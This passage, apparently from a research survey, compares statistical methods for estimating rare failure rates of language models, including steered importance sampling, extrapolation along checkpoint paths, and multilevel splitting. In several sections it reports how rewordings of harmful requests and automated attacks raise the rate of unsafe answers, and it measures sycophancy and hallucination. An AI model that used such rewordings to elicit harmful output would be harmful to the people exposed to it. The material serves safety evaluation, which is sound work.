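KL(p(·|E) ‖ q) = the average of log[p(y|E) / q(y)], with y drawn from p(·|E).

Naive sampling is the case where q = p. For any failure y, p(y|E) is p(y)/P(E), so the ratio in the brackets is always 1/P(E). The divergence is then log(1/P(E)), and the rule gives 1/P(E) samples, or a million for a one-in-a-million failure. This matches the usual number of samples for naive sampling, before the extra factor for high precision.

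A proof by Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, splits the divergence into two parts, which turns the cost into a product:

exp(KL(p(·|E) ‖ q)) = 1/q(E) × exp(KL(p(·|E) ‖ q(·|E))).

The factor 1/q(E) is the number of samples the proposal takes to produce one failure. The other factor measures how much the proposal's failures differ from the original model's. A less safe variant makes failures more common, but the gain can disappear if the variant words its failures differently from the original model.

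Suppose the shop's model has a million equally likely wordings of a forbidden promise. A proposal always makes the promise, but 99.9% of its samples use one of 1,000 favored wordings, and the other 0.1% are spread evenly over the rest. Every sample is a failure, yet under the rule about 1,000 samples are needed. A run of 200 has an 82% chance of containing only favored wordings, which would make its estimate about 1,000 times too low. If the proposal used all million wordings equally often, every wording would have the same weight and a single sample would be enough, so a good proposal doesn't have to visit every wording.

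All 200 weights in the failed run are identical, so their variance is zero despite the failure. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a small sample variance is never a safe sign of convergence. For any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the measured variance will very probably fall within it, whatever the two distributions are. They suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated runs. This would expose the proposal above, because nearly one run in five contains a rarer wording whose weight dominates the total. But they also give an example where the check fails because the neglected outcome is too rare to appear in any of the runs.

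The exponential rule works best when the ratio p(y|E)/q(y) is similar for most failures, and can be badly wrong otherwise. In the earlier example, the wording behind 80% of failures appears in one in a million samples from the proposal. The rule gives about 44,000 samples, but a run of that size has a 4% chance of containing that wording. Beh and colleagues prove that a reliable estimate requires a number of samples much larger than p(y|E)/q(y) for nearly all of the original model's failures. Here the ratio reaches 800,000, so a reliable estimate takes several million samples.

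The divergence also adds up over an answer's tokens, so long answers need a closer match.

### A steered proposal

Angell and colleagues make harmful answers more common by steering, which means shifting the model's internal activations as it writes. Stronger steering produces more failures but takes the proposal further from the original model. They bring it back in two ways:

- Mixing draws each token from a weighted average of the steered and original models' probabilities. If the original model has a share α in the average, no token can have a ratio above 1/α.
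- Switching lets the steered model begin the answer and the original model finish it. After the switch, every token has a ratio of exactly 1.

Mixing alone only weakly limits the weight of a long answer. With α at one half, the weight of a 200-token answer could in principle reach 2²⁰⁰. If the original model generates every token after the tenth, no weight can exceed 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

The method must then choose the steering strength, the share α and the switching point. Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, which tries to minimize the same divergence that appears in the sample-size rule. They can't sample directly from the original model's failures, so they generate a pilot sample with randomly chosen settings and pick the settings φ that maximize

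Σ [p(y) / q_pilot(y)] × C(x, y) × log q_φ(y).

Settings score well if they give high probability to the failures in the pilot, especially those that the original model is likely to write. A kind of failure that never appeared in the pilot doesn't affect the score. The pilot covers 10% of the queries, and the researchers then use one proposal for every query.

Their 313 harmful requests come from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of questions that a safe model should refuse. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of at least 0.75 counts as harmful. The gap between one most-likely answer and 10,000 sampled ones, already described for Llama-3.1-8B, appeared in all five models they tested. These are the shares of requests that drew at least one harmful answer:

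| Model | With one most-likely answer | With 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More sampling can even change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but to more of them after about 1,000 answers per query. (Some of the increase may be false alarms. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of queries, though Olmo's figure suggests that this judge did better than that.)

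Importance sampling with 1,000 answers per query mostly matched the rates from 10,000 ordinary answers. Angell and colleagues report that it needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 are enough to estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴. At that rate, 500 ordinary answers would contain no failures 95% of the time. By the rule, needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples means the divergence fell from 9.2 to between 6.2 and 6.9, so the steered proposals were still far from ideal. The comparison leaves out queries with no failures among the 10,000 ordinary answers, so it can't show how well the method works far below 10⁻⁴.

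They also tested two failures that the prompts didn't request: sycophancy, where the model tells users what they want to hear, and hallucination, where it makes up facts. For each, they used 20 harmless but leading questions, such as one about the mating habits of an octopus that doesn't exist. The questions had to be leading because ordinary ones produce these failures too rarely to give a reliable rate for comparison. An answer counted as a failure if a judge gave it at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. On both models tested, importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size. The advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination.

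### A less favorable test

Liu and colleagues tested the steering method against their own and got much weaker results from it. In one test, a small model continued a children's story, and the continuation was toxic 13 times in about a million ordinary samples, a rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. The steered proposal produced toxic stories 45% of the time, and its estimates averaged 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ over repeated runs of 14,336 samples. That average is compatible with the true rate, which is uncertain because it is estimated from only 13 failures.

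The estimates varied a great deal between individual runs, with a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, compared with an expected 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ for naive sampling with the same number of samples. So the proposal made toxic stories tens of thousands of times more common without reducing the variance. It still had one practical advantage, because only about 11% of its estimates were zero, whereas naive sampling would return zero about 84% of the time.

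On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run, the average estimates were 31% too low for disinformation, 44% too low for hate and harassment, and 129% too high for illegal goods. For disinformation and hate, the proposal gave harmful answers less often than the original model. Its settings were evidently poor for those two categories, so these results reflect the difficulty of choosing a proposal more than the accuracy of importance sampling with a good one.

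A proposal also works well only for the event it was tuned for. Liu and colleagues tuned one for stories with a toxicity score of at least 5, and its estimate was within about 3% of the reference rate. When they lowered the cutoff to 3 and reused the same samples, the estimate was 58% too low. The proposal had concentrated on the most toxic stories and produced too few of the milder ones that the lower cutoff included. A team that changes its judge's threshold may therefore need a new proposal as well as a new count.

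### The same question in other words

Estimates that take less compute make it possible to compare many versions of a question. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to trick the model being tested. The rewordings often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading hostility toward foreigners, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.19 with the worst rewording. For a question about belittling people because of their gender, it rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³.

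Picking the highest of 25 estimates tends to pick one that is too high by chance, and no practical amount of ordinary sampling could check a figure like 5 × 10⁻¹². But the general finding holds up without importance sampling. For 100 of the requests, the researchers drew 100 ordinary answers to the original and to its worst rewording, and counted how many requests drew at least one harmful answer:

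| Model | Original request | Worst rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

A precise estimate for one prompt can be a poor guide to the risk when someone words the same request differently. A shop that found a one-in-a-million refund risk for "Can I still return this?" would still know little about the risk for "Is it too late to send this back?"

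Angell and colleagues therefore used the estimates for many queries together to predict the worst of n new ones. If F(τ) is the fraction of tested queries with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

They measured F on 30% of the 7,725 rewordings, and its predictions closely matched the other 70%. This gives an estimate of the harmful meaning's own probability for each query, which the fixed-sentence forecasts lacked. But the random split made the test fairly easy, since nearly every request had rewordings in both groups. The formula also can't predict a query worse than any in the test set, because F is 1 above the highest measured probability, which makes the predicted chance zero.

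### Following a trend to the original model

Extrapolation starts from blends of the original model and a less safe variant. At each token, a blend combines the scores that the two models give to every possible next token. The blends form a path, with failures common at one end and rare at the other. An existing method called logit-path extrapolation uses the path as follows:

1. Sample and judge answers at several points where failures are common, but not so common that nearly every answer fails.
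2. Plot the logarithm of the failure rate against the position on the path.
3. Fit a straight line and read off its value at the original model.

If the failure rate is 10% four steps from the original model, 1% three steps away and 0.1% two steps away, extending the line gives 10⁻⁵ for the original model. Small errors in the slope add up over four steps. If the rate falls by 1.1 powers of ten per step instead of 1, the estimate is off by a factor of 2.5.

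There is some reason to expect a straight line for a single token, because the log-odds between any two tokens change at a constant rate along the path. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, point out that this doesn't make the failure rate of whole answers follow a line. They found roughly straight stretches in their measurements, but the pattern may not hold in other cases.

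A meaning may not follow this pattern because the probabilities of its wordings can change at different rates. Suppose the original model writes "Your money is on its way" with probability 10⁻⁵ and "We will refund you" with probability 10⁻⁷. Each step toward the less safe variant leaves the first probability unchanged and multiplies the second by ten. After four and five steps, "We will refund you" has probabilities of 10⁻³ and 10⁻², so the other sentence adds little to the total. Extending the line through these two points back to the original model, on a log scale, gives an estimate of 10⁻⁷, about 100 times below the true total.

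The trend can also bend the other way, because a failure rate can't exceed 100% and so levels off at the less safe end. A straight line fitted there is too shallow, so it overestimates the original model's failure rate.

### One batch instead of several

Reichherzer and colleagues' method, ALE, uses two checkpoints (saved versions of a model), one from before and one from after fine-tuning meant to suppress a failure. The difference between them gives a direction, which ALE can follow from the later checkpoint back through the earlier one and beyond, until failures become common.

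Their main example is Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to write code that always takes the same time to compare secret codes. An answer fails if it uses an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. A program parses each answer to check for this. Two thousand answers from each checkpoint typically contain no failures, which is too few to tell whether the fine-tuning helped. A line through four points on the path, using 4,096 answers in total, came within a factor of about 2.5 of the true rate for both checkpoints. Direct measurement took about 87 times as many answers. Reichherzer and colleagues attribute part of this success to luck, since they picked the four points by eye and the line already stopped fitting at points just beyond them.

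Instead of choosing by eye, ALE uses a scan that needs no judge. At each of a range of positions along the path, it samples answers (128 in the main example) and measures their KL divergence from the earlier checkpoint. If moving along the path changed only how often the model fails, this divergence would determine the failure rate. It would level off at log(1/P(E)), the same quantity as in the naive sampling rule, once every answer was a failure. But the content of the failures and the harmless answers also changes along the path, so ALE uses the scan only to find where the rate seems to rise steadily, and measures at the far end of that stretch.

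It then judges a single batch of 1,024 answers at that position. Counting the failures gives the rate there, and the slope comes from the failures' own probabilities:

slope of log P(E) = the average, over the sampled failures y, of the slope of log p(y).

The identity holds because P(E) is the sum of its wordings' probabilities, and each wording contributes to the total's growth in proportion to its share. Both checkpoints' token probabilities are already available from generating the answers, so each slope costs little extra. The estimate for a model Δ steps back along the path is

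failure rate in the batch × exp(−Δ × slope).

In the main example, 124 of 1,024 answers (about 12%) failed at a position 5.5 steps from the fine-tuned model. If the slope were 1.5 per step, the estimate for the fine-tuned model would be about 3 × 10⁻⁵. With a slope of 1.4, the estimate would be 1.7 times as high. ALE gives no extrapolated estimate if more than half the batch fails, if there are fewer than two failures, or if the slope isn't positive.

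### How the two approaches compared

Reichherzer and colleagues also applied importance sampling to the same batch, which allows a direct comparison. They added a version that chose its proposal using a judged pilot and Angell and colleagues' cross-entropy criterion, but stayed on ALE's path and didn't use steering. The tests covered 29 failure rates for short expressions and 12 for longer functions from CWEval, a secure programming benchmark. In the table, the typical error is the median factor by which an estimate missed the measured rate, the average ratio is the geometric mean of the estimate divided by the measured rate, and the spread is the factor by which that ratio typically varied. A perfect method would score 1 on all three.

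| Tests | Method | Typical error | Average ratio | Spread | Judged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short expressions | ALE extrapolation | 1.36 | 0.91 | 1.78 | 14,300 |
| Short expressions | Importance sampling, same batch | 1.35 | 0.68 | 1.55 | 14,300 |
| Short expressions | Importance sampling, judged pilot | 1.19 | 0.85 | 1.32 | 56,100 |
| Functions | ALE extrapolation | 1.39 | 1.21 | 2.36 | 7,200 |
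| Functions | Importance sampling, same batch | 1.30 | 0.78 | 6.25 | 7,200 |
| Functions | Importance sampling, judged pilot | 1.42 | 0.52 | 4.10 | 20,700 |

ALE's extrapolation came within a factor of three of the measured rate in 37 of the 41 cases, at rates down to a few in 100,000. On the 32 short-expression rates where both ALE and a four-point line gave an estimate, ALE's typical error was 1.35 and the line's was 2.11, with the same number of judged answers for each.

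ALE mainly reduces the number of answers that need judging. It still generated 50,200 answers for the short expressions, including the unjudged scan, nearly as many as the version with a pilot. Judging fewer answers helps little when the judge is a quick parser, as it was here, but is worthwhile when a person or a large model must judge each one.

Importance sampling did best on short expressions because they could fail in only one way. The functions could fail in several ways, and both versions of importance sampling were very inaccurate when the batch rarely contained the kinds of failure that the target model produced. In the most extreme case, their estimates were 60 to 80 times too low, while extrapolation was only 31% too high. Extrapolation also had large errors, including one estimate about eight times too low and another five times too high. In the first of these cases, all of the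 target's counted failures used the safe loading function and failed the security test only because they didn't catch an error. The remaining failures were therefore of a different kind than the fine-tuning had targeted.

The best place to measure also differs between the methods. When Reichherzer and colleagues moved two steps further toward the less safe end, importance sampling still came within a factor of three on all 35 rates in that test. Extrapolation came that close on only six of the 35 after a single step, because the failure rate had started to level off. On another function, 698 of 1,024 answers failed, and extrapolation would have overestimated the two checkpoints' rates by factors of about 11 and 71. The researchers added the 50% limit on failures after seeing that result, so this case doesn't test the limit.

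### Bias, variance and access

Importance sampling is unbiased if the proposal can produce every failure, but most individual estimates can still be too low, while rare, huge overestimates bring up the average. The average ratios for importance sampling in the table are all below 1, which fits this pattern.

Extrapolation is biased whenever the true curve bends, and more samples don't help. Reichherzer and colleagues show that its error, as a logarithm, is at most

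error in the batch's rate + Δ × error in the slope + CΔ²/2,

where C is the greatest curvature between the batch and the target. The first two terms shrink as the batch grows, but the last doesn't, and it quadruples when the distance doubles. Nobody can measure C over the whole interval without sampling the region where failures are rare.

Importance sampling would be harder still for outputs much longer than those in these tests. Angell and colleagues outline how to extend their formula to models that reason before answering, where the weight covers both the reasoning and the answer. If the proposal's divergence averaged just 0.005 per token over 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the rule would require about 5 × 10²¹ samples. Switching back to the original model early could avoid most of this divergence, but only if sampling a short opening from the proposal is enough to make the failure common.

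The methods also need different access to the model:

| Method | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Naive sampling | Answers from the model |
| Steered importance sampling | The model's weights, and examples of the behavior for finding a steering direction |
| Logit-path extrapolation | Full next-token scores from the model and a less safe variant with the same vocabulary |
| ALE | Full next-token probabilities from two checkpoints, and a difference between them that affects the failure |

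An outside tester who can only chat with a commercial model is limited to naive sampling. Developers have everything on the list, but ALE doesn't help them with a failure that their fine-tuning left unchanged.

ALE reports the importance sampling estimate next to the extrapolated one as a cross-check. A large gap between them is a useful warning, but close agreement is weaker evidence because both estimates come from the same failures. In the example of the two refund sentences, a batch of 1,024 answers five steps from the original model would contain about ten promises, almost certainly all "We will refund you". Both methods would give 10⁻⁷, while the true rate is about 10⁻⁵.

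## Can an estimator approach a rare meaning in steps?

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. It works without a less safe variant of the model or a proposal distribution that already produces failures. However, it needs a graded score for how close an output is to the event, and a meaning has no logit that could serve as that score.

### What makes a score good

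The ideal score for an unfinished answer is the probability that the failure will follow. In the shop's case, this might be 10⁻⁶ before the model has written anything, 10⁻⁴ after "Good news! We", and 0.1 after "Good news! We will refund". An estimator that copied answers in proportion to this score would waste almost no samples. But the first of these values is the probability we want to estimate, so any score used in practice is an approximation.

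*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sets a weaker requirement, that the share of failures among answers scoring above a threshold increases as the threshold rises. The score should also take many different values. If a judge returns only 0 or 1, splitting has just one threshold to use, and its first stage is the same as naive sampling. Dorman and colleagues warn of a similar problem for methods that shift a model's distribution gradually, because a yes-or-no label has no intermediate values. They suggest guiding the search with a smoother score, such as the number of words that hint at unsafe text.

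A score can also rise gradually toward only one wording of the failure. In the earlier example, the model writes "We will refund you" with probability 2 × 10⁻⁷ and "Your money is on its way" with probability 8 × 10⁻⁷. If the score counts words about refunds and jumps to its maximum when a judge confirms a forbidden promise, it rises gradually toward the first sentence but stays flat until the second is complete. With 10,000 answers per stage, the first batch doesn't contain the second sentence in about 99.2% of runs. If later edits never produce it either, these runs give an estimate of about 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is five times too low. In the other 0.8%, one of the first 10,000 answers contains it and is kept at every stage, so the estimate is about 10⁻⁴, which is 100 times too high. As with under-coverage in importance sampling, only the average over many runs is correct.

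Liu and colleagues found that the choice of score affected their estimates of how often a small model gives a toxic continuation to a story about two friends. A score that used only the toxicity rating gave 5.2 × 10⁻⁵, with a relative error of 42%. Three scores that used the model's hidden activations gave between 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, with relative errors of 11% to 21%. When the researchers lowered the cutoff to include roughly ten times as many stories, all four estimates agreed to within about 20%. One plausible explanation is that a story can look harmless until shortly before it turns toxic, so its toxicity rating rises too late to guide the search.

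### Splitting on a judge's rating

Suppose a judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for how close it comes to promising a forbidden refund, and a rating of 90 or more counts as a failure. The shop wants to know how often one customer message leads to such an answer:

1. It samples 1,000 answers. The 100th-highest rating is 12, so 12 becomes the first threshold.
2. It copies the 100 answers that reached the threshold until it has 1,000 again.
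3. It tries to alter each copy 20 times. Each time, it cuts the answer at a random point, lets the model write a new ending, and keeps the new version only if it still rates at least 12.
4. It finds the 100th-highest rating in the new batch, makes that the next threshold, and repeats.

The run might go like this:

| Batch | Next threshold | Share of the batch that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.10 |
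| 2 | 31 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 52 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 82 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 90 (failure) | 0.14 |

The estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.14, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. The judge reads 101,000 answers: the first 1,000 and 20,000 rewrites for each of the five later batches. If the answers within each batch were independent, the relative error would be about 23%, and naive sampling would need about 14 million answers to match it. The real error is larger because copies of the same answer stay similar. (If answers vary in length, the rule for keeping a rewrite also needs a correction for length.)

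The example depends on the judge giving varied ratings. If 950 of the first 1,000 answers were rated 0, the 100th-highest rating would be 0 and every answer would reach it. A program that still recorded a share of 0.10 would make the estimate ten times too low. If 999 answers were rated 0, the whole run would descend from the one answer rated above 0. A judge with five possible scores, like the one Angell and colleagues used, could easily cause both problems.

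### Tilting and editing whole answers

Dorman and colleagues use a graded property of the whole text but no fixed thresholds. They choose a property φ and tilt the model's distribution toward high values of it:

p_b(y) ∝ p(y | x) × exp(b × φ(y)).

With b = 0, this is the original model. A larger b makes answers with high φ more common, and a negative b favors low φ. To sample from the tilted distribution, they use a Markov chain, a random walk that moves from one complete answer to the next:

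1. Start with an ordinary answer and cut it at a random point.
2. Let the model write a new ending.
3. Accept the new version if φ rises. If φ falls by d, accept it with probability exp(−b × d).
4. Repeat many times, then increase b a little and continue from the latest answer.

The model's probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule because the model wrote both endings. The method therefore needs only text, as long as the tester can give the model the beginning of an answer to continue.

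The last step turns the tilted samples into probabilities under the original model. Dorman and colleagues pool the samples from every value of b, along with 200,000 ordinary completions, and weight each one by

1 / Σ αₖ exp(bₖ × φ(y)) / Zₖ, with the sum running over the values of b.

Here αₖ is the share of the pool that came from the kth value of b, and Zₖ is the unknown normalizing constant of the distribution at that value. The multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, a technique from statistical physics, solves for all the constants at once. It works only if the samples for neighboring values of b overlap enough.

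Their tests used TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, with one prompt that breaks off partway through the word "rhinoceros" and completions of 100 tokens. One property was the automated readability index, which estimates the reading level a text requires:

4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43.

A value of 1 corresponds to a reader aged five to six and a value of 14 to a university student, so a high value is a kind of failure for a model that writes for children. The other property was the log-probability of the completion, which identifies text that the model is extremely likely or unlikely to produce.

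For each property, the tilted runs took about 400 million tokens. Dorman and colleagues also generated 4.2 million ordinary completions, using about the same number of tokens, but these provide little information about probabilities below 2 × 10⁻⁷. The tilted runs reached densities several orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling, including readability values well beyond those in the training data. The researchers had no independent way to check these estimates. Doubling the length of the runs changed some of the tail estimates by nearly their full value, and the researchers consider those likely to be right only to an order of magnitude.

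Many of the completions that scored as hardest to read repeat one syllable, as in a character called "Trurururu" whose name grows longer and longer. The formula counts characters per word, so a very long word raises the index as much as advanced vocabulary would. The model gives this text a fairly high probability, so the behavior is real, but it is probably not what someone asking about difficult stories has in mind. A search guided by a judge's rating could similarly drift toward text that the judge rates too highly.

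Strongly tilted chains often got stuck in this repetitive text because almost any new ending would lower the index. The beginning of an answer is also hard to change, because an early cut is unlikely and discards nearly all the text that gave the answer its high index. This could be a major problem for a refund promise, since an answer that opens with a refusal may need a new opening before it can become a promise. Dorman and colleagues suggest swapping answers between strongly and weakly tilted chains, and using models that can rewrite the middle of a text.

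### Predicting the failure from a partial answer

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) try to learn the ideal score directly in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. They train a function ψ, called a twist, to predict from a partial text how likely the event is to follow. They train it contrastively, raising ψ for partial texts that lead to the event and lowering it for those that the current ψ scores too highly.

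The estimator extends K partial answers one token at a time. After each token, an answer gets the weight

[p(token) / q(token)] × ψ(new text) / ψ(old text),

where q is the distribution that supplied the token. The method then copies answers in proportion to their weights and drops others to keep the total at K. A token that raises the predicted chance of failure from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ has a weight of 100 if q is the original model. It therefore gets 100 times as many copies, on average, as a token that leaves the prediction unchanged. The estimate is the product of the average weights at every step.

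At the last token, the judge's verdict on the complete answer replaces ψ(new text). Each prediction appears once in a numerator and once, at the next step, in a denominator, so prediction errors cancel on average and the estimate is unbiased however bad ψ is. A bad ψ still makes the estimate noisy, and a ψ that doesn't account for one kind of failure causes the same problem as a score that rises along only one route.

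Zhao and colleagues also bound the true probability from above and below. The average logarithm of the estimates is a lower bound on the logarithm of the true probability. The upper bound requires one of the K answers in each run to be an exact sample from the target distribution, which here means a failure sampled from the original model.

The earlier proposal that almost never writes "Your money is on its way" illustrates this. Without any copying, the method reduces to ordinary importance sampling, and 1,000 samples from that proposal nearly always give an estimate of 2 × 10⁻⁷. If a real failure replaces one of the 1,000, it is the neglected sentence four times in five, and the estimate then rises to 8 × 10⁻⁴. Averaging the logarithms of the estimates gives an upper bound of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The true value of 10⁻⁶ lies between 2 × 10⁻⁷ and this bound, and the width of that range is a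 clear sign of a problem that the ordinary runs alone would not have revealed.

For rare failures, the upper bound is hard to obtain because naive sampling rarely finds an exact failure. Failures written by a less safe variant of the model can't be used instead, because they come in different proportions. The lower bound also has a problem when the event is yes-or-no, because a single run that ends without a failure gives an estimate of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity.

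Zhao and colleagues used the method to draw undesirable text from a pretrained model, write reviews with a chosen sentiment and fill in missing passages. They used their bounds to measure how closely the samples matched the target distribution. When events are very rare, ψ is hard to train because almost none of the training examples contain a failure. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, address this by repeatedly training the base model on its own guided outputs, which makes the target more likely each round. Estimating the original model's risk would still require weights that use the original model's probabilities.

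### Climbing through prompts

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to the prompt, which the methods so far hold fixed. Its method, RARETRAP, needs only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial models. It looks for two failures that waste computing: answers of at least 20,000 tokens and answers that repeat themselves almost completely.

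Both come with a graded score. For the first, it is the number of tokens. For the second, it is

1 − D₂ × D₃ × D₄,

where Dₙ is the fraction of n-token sequences in the answer that are distinct. If each fraction is one fifth, the score is 0.992, just above the cutoff of 0.99.

Splitting also needs prompts that it can alter slightly. RARETRAP represents each prompt as a list of 200 numbers drawn from a normal distribution. A fixed formula turns the list into 40 points in the token embedding space of a second, usually smaller model, and the token nearest each point becomes part of the prompt. A small change to the numbers changes some of the tokens. The open models always pick their most likely token, so the prompt is their only source of randomness.

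In one run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the first threshold was 878 tokens, the length reached by the top tenth of answers to the first 1,000 prompts. The next two thresholds were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the final batch reached 20,000. The run used 3,700 answers and estimated the probability of reaching 20,000 tokens at 3.35 × 10⁻⁴. At that rate, 3,700 ordinary samples would contain only one or two such answers. The smallest estimate, 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, was for answers of at least 6,000 tokens from the same model at a lower reasoning setting. GPT-5.4 reached 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of prompts, nearly always because hidden reasoning used up the whole token budget and the model returned no visible text.

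Length works well as a score even though the failure can appear suddenly. With Qwen3-14B, the last threshold before 20,000 tokens was only 645, yet about a third of the prompts in the next batch produced answers that reached 20,000. Prompts that produce somewhat long answers are apparently close to prompts that produce endless ones.

Eshra and colleagues compared four of their settings with naive sampling, using five runs for each. The averages all fell within the 95% intervals from naive sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities covered by those comparisons. They also note that tied scores can bias the estimates, and their program doesn't correct this bias.

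These probabilities describe strings of tokens that few users would type. Building the prompts from a different model's tokens sometimes changed the estimate by up to two orders of magnitude. For example, gpt-oss-20b wrote at least 20,000 tokens for 30.5% of prompts built from its own tokens, but for only 1.8% of prompts built from a small Qwen model's tokens. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as a way to compare models under identical conditions, not as failure rates in real use. A shop could run the same procedure with a judge's refund rating in place of the token count, but it would learn only how often jumbled prompts produce forbidden promises.

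### A score from a judge's hidden states

Wang and colleagues come closest to splitting on a dangerous meaning. Their method, SCARCE, estimates how often a model gives an unsafe answer, defined as one to which the judge Llama-Guard-3-8B assigns a probability above 0.80 of being unsafe. To compute the score, they average the judge's last-layer activations over the text, compress the result to 64 numbers, and take its position along a single direction in that space. The best direction they found was the one along which the answers vary most.

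A high score isn't the same as an unsafe verdict, so they correct for the difference:

P(unsafe) = P(score above the cutoff) × precision / recall.

Precision is the share of answers scoring above the cutoff that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe answers that score above the cutoff. Suppose 10⁻⁵ of answers score above the cutoff, 90% of those are unsafe, and they include a quarter of all unsafe answers. The corrected estimate is 10⁻⁵ × 0.9 / 0.25, or 3.6 × 10⁻⁵.

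To test the method, Wang and colleagues had an attacking model make repeated attempts to draw unsafe answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This produced 40,320 judged records. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, which isn't rare. The rarity comes from an assumption that only a small fraction η of users attack the model, so that

P(unsafe answer) ≈ η × P(unsafe answer | attack).

With η between 0.001 and 0.1, estimates from the best score differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so this agreement doesn't establish that the estimates are accurate to within a few percent. The smallest estimates, about 8 × 10⁻⁶, came from a second style of attack with η set to 10⁻⁴. The splitting took about 0.3 seconds in one setting, and nearly all the work is in producing and judging the labeled answers.

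The small probabilities make this look like a stronger test of rare-event estimation than it is. Estimating a 10% attack success rate to within 10% relative error takes about 900 attacks, and multiplying by an assumed η leaves the relative error unchanged. Wang and colleagues calculate their reference values this way. Their formula also treats unsafe answers to ordinary users as negligible. With η at 0.001 and a 10% success rate, attacks contribute 10⁻⁴ to the total. If ordinary requests drew an unsafe answer once in 10,000 times, those answers would double the total, so a developer would want to measure that rare probability too.

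The experiments are more informative about how to choose a score. These are the average relative errors for some of the scores they tried:

| Score | Average error |
|---|---|
| Direction of greatest variation | 2.6% |
| Line from the average safe answer to the average unsafe one | 2.8% |
| Distance from the unsafe answers, adjusted for their spread | 57% |
| Classifier trained on the labels (logistic regression) | 115% |
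| The safe-to-unsafe line, rotated by 90 degrees | about 4,000% |

The rotated line had been the most accurate score in an earlier test on handwritten digits, so a score that works for one kind of event can be useless for another. The trained classifier separated safe from unsafe answers best by a common statistical measure, but it still gave poor estimates. Wang and colleagues' explanation amounts to the false-positive floor, which here affects the score instead of the final verdict. At η = 0.001, the estimate doubles if harmless answers cross the cutoff one-thousandth as often as attacks do.

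The correction also depends on the kind of failure. For the second style of attack, with η at 0.001, the same score with the old precision and recall gave an estimate that was 58% of the target value. Remeasuring both raised the estimate to 103%. A team facing an unfamiliar kind of failure would first need enough labeled examples of it to measure precision and recall.

### Features of text and meanings

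The four methods compare as follows:

| Method | Event | Score | Source of chance | Smallest probability | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorman and colleagues' tilting | Extreme readability index or log-probability | The same quantity | The answer to one prompt | Well below 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 400 million tokens per property |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Undesirable text or a chosen sentiment | A learned prediction | The answer to one prompt | For both bounds, about what naive sampling can find | Training a predictor for each event |
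| RARETRAP | A very long or repetitive answer | Length or repetition | A prompt made from random numbers | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | Up to 3,700 answers |
| SCARCE | A judge's unsafe verdict | A direction in the judge's hidden states | The attack, and whether a user attacks | About 8 × 10⁻⁶, with η assumed | Tens of thousands of judged answers |

Readability, log-probability, length and repetition are features of text that a formula can compute exactly, and the same number is used both as the score and to define the event. Excessive length is itself the harm, because every extra token costs money. Undesirable text and unsafe answers are meanings, so the score only approximates the event. The first row has the smallest probability that comes from the model's own randomness, and that probability is for a feature.

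The most direct way to adapt the method to a refund promise would be to tilt the sampling by a judge's graded rating and count only the answers that a stricter check confirms. Dorman and colleagues' framework allows this, because the property that guides the search can differ from the one that defines the event. Their experiments generated about eight million completions per property, so rating that many at a hundredth of a cent each would cost about $800.

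It would be harder to notice that the search had missed some kinds of forbidden promise. Dorman and colleagues test convergence by checking that separate chains agree, but chains that all start from ordinary answers can agree while missing the same kind of promise. The check would be stricter if some chains started from forbidden promises written by a less safe variant of the model. If those chains stay among wordings that the others never reach, the rating is guiding the search to only some of the forbidden promises.

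## Can activations replace examples of the failure?

Importance sampling, multilevel splitting and extrapolation from a less safe variant all need examples of the failure. If a search never produces a forbidden refund promise, these methods return either zero or no estimate. ARC wants to estimate the probability from the model's activations and weights instead, so that it can cover failures nobody has produced.

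### Failures that a search can't find

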